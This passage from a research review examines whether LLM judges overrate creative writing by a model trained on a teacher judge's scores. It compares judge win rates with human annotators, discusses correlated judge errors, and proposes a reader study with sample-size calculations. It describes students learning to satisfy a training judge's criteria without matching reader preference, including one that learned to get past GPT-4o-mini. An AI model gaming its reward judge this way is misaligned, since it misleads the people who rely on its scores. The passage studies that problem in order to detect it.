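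The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash compare models' texts on EQ-Bench Creative, and the trained student came third of 14, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They argue that the ranking doesn't reflect a judge's preference for its own writing, since Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below the student's. A more serious concern is that Gemini 3 Flash was also the teacher, so it may favour a student trained on its scores.

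To check this, they repeated the comparison for five of the models with Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, as the judge. Claude also ranked the trained student second, after GPT-5.4. Its ranking differed from Gemini's only in the order of two models that Gemini had rated almost equal.

*POLARIS* used the held-out judges to score only the finished student. During training, the researchers tracked its progress on new prompts with the teacher's own scores, which were still rising at the end. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade their student throughout training and tracked the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. Without such measurements, one can't tell whether an earlier version of the *POLARIS* student would have scored higher with GPT-5.4.

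### Two annotators and twenty prompts

For the human study, Rajendhran and colleagues drew 8 prompts from EQ-Bench Creative and 12 from LongBench-Write. The trained student, its untrained version and Qwen3.5-27B each responded to all 20, producing 60 texts. Two annotators with experience in copyediting or freelance writing read every text without knowing which model wrote it. They rated each text separately, because comparing long texts side by side is tiring. The researchers then counted a win for the model whose text had the higher overall score, on a scale of 1 to 5.

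Two annotators each compared every pair of models on 20 prompts, giving 40 comparisons per pair. The trained student won 23 against its untrained version, lost 9 and tied 8. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. Against the 27-billion-parameter model, it won 14, lost 13 and tied 13, a win rate of 51.2%.

The two annotators often disagreed, and their overall scores for the same text differed by 1.13 points on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.538 and the weighted kappa was 0.364. The ICC is higher because it measures the reliability of the two annotators' average score. The equivalent ICC for a single annotator is about 0.37, almost the same as the kappa.

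The annotators' comments describe faults that the scores don't show. The annotators praised the trained student's voice, atmosphere and ambition but repeatedly found its language heavy, full of jargon or "try hard". They also noticed details that contradicted each other and transitions that made no sense. One annotator liked the writing in a story about a reformed hacker on a first date but thought it could not make up for "the logical incoherence throughout the story".

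In some of the published examples, the automatic judge missed these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a ghost story about "light debt" full marks for coherence and 83 out of 100 overall. The two annotators gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for coherence. One found it deeply creative, while the other wrote, "Just bizarre. Not scary. Not a ghost story". The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

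The annotators tended to rate Qwen3.5-27B as more coherent than the trained student. GPT-5.4 gave the student the higher average coherence score under both rubrics and in every length range, although it was scoring stories for different prompts.

### Were the judges too generous?

A gain of 33.6 points on a scale from −159 to 108 can't be compared directly with a win rate of 67.5%. The judges' pairwise comparisons are closer to what the annotators' scores measure. The published Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, convert into expected win rates:

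expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

The student's rating is 315 points above the untrained model's when Gemini 3 Flash is the judge, which gives 86%. These are the figures for all three pairs of models:

| Comparison | Gemini 3 Flash (teacher) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Annotators (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained student against untrained | 86% | 80% | 67.5% (55–80%) |
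| Qwen3.5-27B against untrained | 72% | 72% | 67.5% (53–81%) |
| Trained student against Qwen3.5-27B | 70% | 61% | 51% (41–61%) |

Noise in the annotators' ratings could explain most of the gap in the first row, because inconsistent ratings pull a win rate towards 50%. If the annotators' disagreement were purely random error and scores were normally distributed, removing that error would raise the 67.5% win rate to about 77%, close to Claude's figure.

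The last row is harder to explain this way, because removing noise from a near tie would still leave a near tie. The annotators placed the trained student and Qwen3.5-27B equally far above the untrained model. Both judges placed the trained student further ahead, with the teacher giving it the largest lead. This is the pattern to expect if training raised the judges' opinion of the stories more than the readers'.

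Comparing the judges' results with the annotators' gives only weak evidence, because the judges compared texts on one criterion at a time, while the annotators gave overall scores. More than half of the annotators' prompts also came from a benchmark that the judges' comparisons didn't use, and some asked for texts such as a wedding speech. The human study confirms that training improved the student's writing, but it is too small to measure by how much.

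### Tastes that judges share

A held-out judge is good at catching errors that only the teacher makes. For example, the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues rejected most of what one student had newly learned to get past GPT-4o-mini. An independent medical benchmark confirmed the problem, as the student's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

If the teacher and the held-out judge overrate the same thing, however, both scores rise together. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false successes by cause and found nearly the same mix for their weak and strong training judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. In about a third of the false successes, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements.

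Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges are wrong about the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each picked the right answer in 91–93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

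effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so the second and third judges together added less than half a judge's worth of independent evidence. Using judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was 0.42 among strong judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between strong and weak judges, it was only 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The pairs came from a general benchmark for reward models, so errors about stories may overlap more or less.

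Two other studies found similar overlap. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another kind of automatic judge and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an LLM judge's preferences in fiction can differ from readers'. It compares ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 stories by five language models. Readers saw little difference in creativity, rating the human stories 3.16 on average and the machine-written ones 3.27. The LLM judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every machine-written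 story a perfect 5. This judge could not have shown whether training had made a student more creative, because the student's stories would probably have got full marks before training too.

For the human-written stories, the judge's scores had a Kendall correlation with readers' scores of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to how elaborate a story was, while readers' ratings depended more on novelty, originality and surprise.

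The annotators criticised the *POLARIS* student for heavy language, which a judge that favours elaborate writing could miss. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate increasingly absurd variations of a plain sentence about a man walking in the rain. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave higher scores to pseudo-literary nonsense, such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". GPT-5.4 was the main held-out judge in *POLARIS*, so it may have overlooked some of the overwrought writing that Gemini had let through.

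But GPT-5.4 also gave the student poor marks for purple prose and forced metaphors. The judge detected these faults when a rubric named them, but they counted for little in the total, which rose because other criteria improved. It therefore helps to report a held-out judge's scores for each criterion, and to include criteria for faults that readers have complained about.

LLM judges sometimes agree with human readers. The judge in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. It did slightly worse than individual people on quality but slightly better on genre, tone and style, partly because the researchers compared it with the annotators' combined verdict.

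Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no second judge. The student writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compute how probable those answers are for the student with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the student learns to write the way the rubric describes. In four training runs on medical and science questions, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Researchers could use it to decide when to stop training, with little extra computation. However, it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, and no one has reported trying it on stories.

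Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure how accurate judges are and which errors they share. For stories, those labels have to come from human readers.

### A reader study for a very small student

A human study could use the stories that Mayer Martins and colleagues published. The design below draws on the evidence in this and earlier sections and is not an established standard.

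Each reader would see two stories by the 90M student in random order, without being told where they came from. One would come from the first few batches of training, when the student had barely changed, and the other from the last few. Both would continue the same opening, so the student's task would be equally hard each time.

The two stories in each pair should be about equally long, say within 10% of each other, because training made the stories longer and readers may favour length, as Reddit users did in LitBench. But early stories that run to 80 words are untypical, so a second, unmatched set of pairs would show whether readers prefer the late stories as the student writes them. Trimming the stories in both sets to their last full sentence would keep readers from judging them by where the 90-token limit cut them off.

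The late stories should cover the whole range of the teacher's scores. A random sample would contain mostly low totals and few of the high-scoring stories, where an overgenerous teacher does the most damage. If each score level supplies the same number of pairs, the overall win rate has to be weighted by how common each level is. Here is an invented example:

| Teacher's total | Share of late stories | Share of pairs read | Readers prefer the late story |
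|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Middle | 40% | 33% | 60% |
| High | 20% | 33% | 80% |

The plain average of the three win rates is 63%, but weighting each level by its share of the student's output gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 80%, or 60%, which is the win rate for the student's typical output. The separate win rates also help check the teacher's scores. If readers liked the high-scoring stories no better than the low-scoring ones, the scores would be a poor guide to quality by the end of training.

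Readers should first choose the story they prefer, so that the criteria don't influence the choice. They would then rate both stories for readability, coherence and creativity, using the teacher's descriptions of each score. These ratings would show which qualities improved. Researchers could also use them to measure within-model agreement on the trained student's stories, or even the advantage correlation, with people in place of Claude.

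The readers should come from outside the research team, unlike the annotators in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. Screening out careless readers as OpenMEVA did also removes people with unusual tastes. Showing readers a few pairs twice, and a few pairs in which one text is scrambled words, would detect carelessness without excluding people for their tastes.

A held-out judge should compare the same pairs of stories as the human readers. If its choices match theirs, researchers have some grounds for using it on the many stories that people don't have time to read.

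Two more comparisons would address gaps in the original experiment. One would compare the trained student with a student trained on the length bonus alone. The other would compare the 90M student after reinforcement learning with the 500M student before it, since the claim about 410 million words depends on this comparison.

### How many comparisons to collect

The number of comparisons depends on how small a preference the study needs to detect. Assume a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a preference that really exists. For a true win rate of p, the usual approximation is

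n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

For p = 0.65, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.40, or 1.38. Dividing by 0.15 gives about 9.2, and squaring that gives about 85.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 47 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 55% | about 780 |

If the win rate is half as far from 50%, detecting the difference takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Ties don't show which story is better, so if readers can't decide in a fifth of the pairs, getting 85 usable comparisons takes about 106 pairs.

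The comparisons also have to be independent. If three people read each of 85 pairs, they make 255 choices, but people who read the same pair tend to agree. If the correlation between their choices is 0.3, the formula for the effective number of judges gives only about 159 independent choices. Having readers compare 255 different pairs would give a more precise win rate for the same effort, but some pairs still need several readers to show how much readers agree.

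The true win rate here is how often individual readers choose the late story, counting their inconsistent choices. If a perfectly consistent panel would prefer the late stories 65% of the time, readers as inconsistent as the *POLARIS* annotators would choose them only about 59% of the time. Detecting that smaller preference takes about 230 comparisons, so a study planned around 85 comparisons could easily miss it.

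A result near 50% also needs careful interpretation, particularly in the comparison with the 500M student, where a tie would support the original claim. With 85 comparisons, the 95% interval around a tie runs from about 39% to 61%, so there could still be a clear preference for either student. With 780 comparisons, it runs from about 46% to 54%.

Even the larger study is practical for stories this short. At two minutes per pair, 85 comparisons would take less than three hours and 780 would take 26 hours, about as long as the two *POLARIS* annotators spent on their 60 texts.
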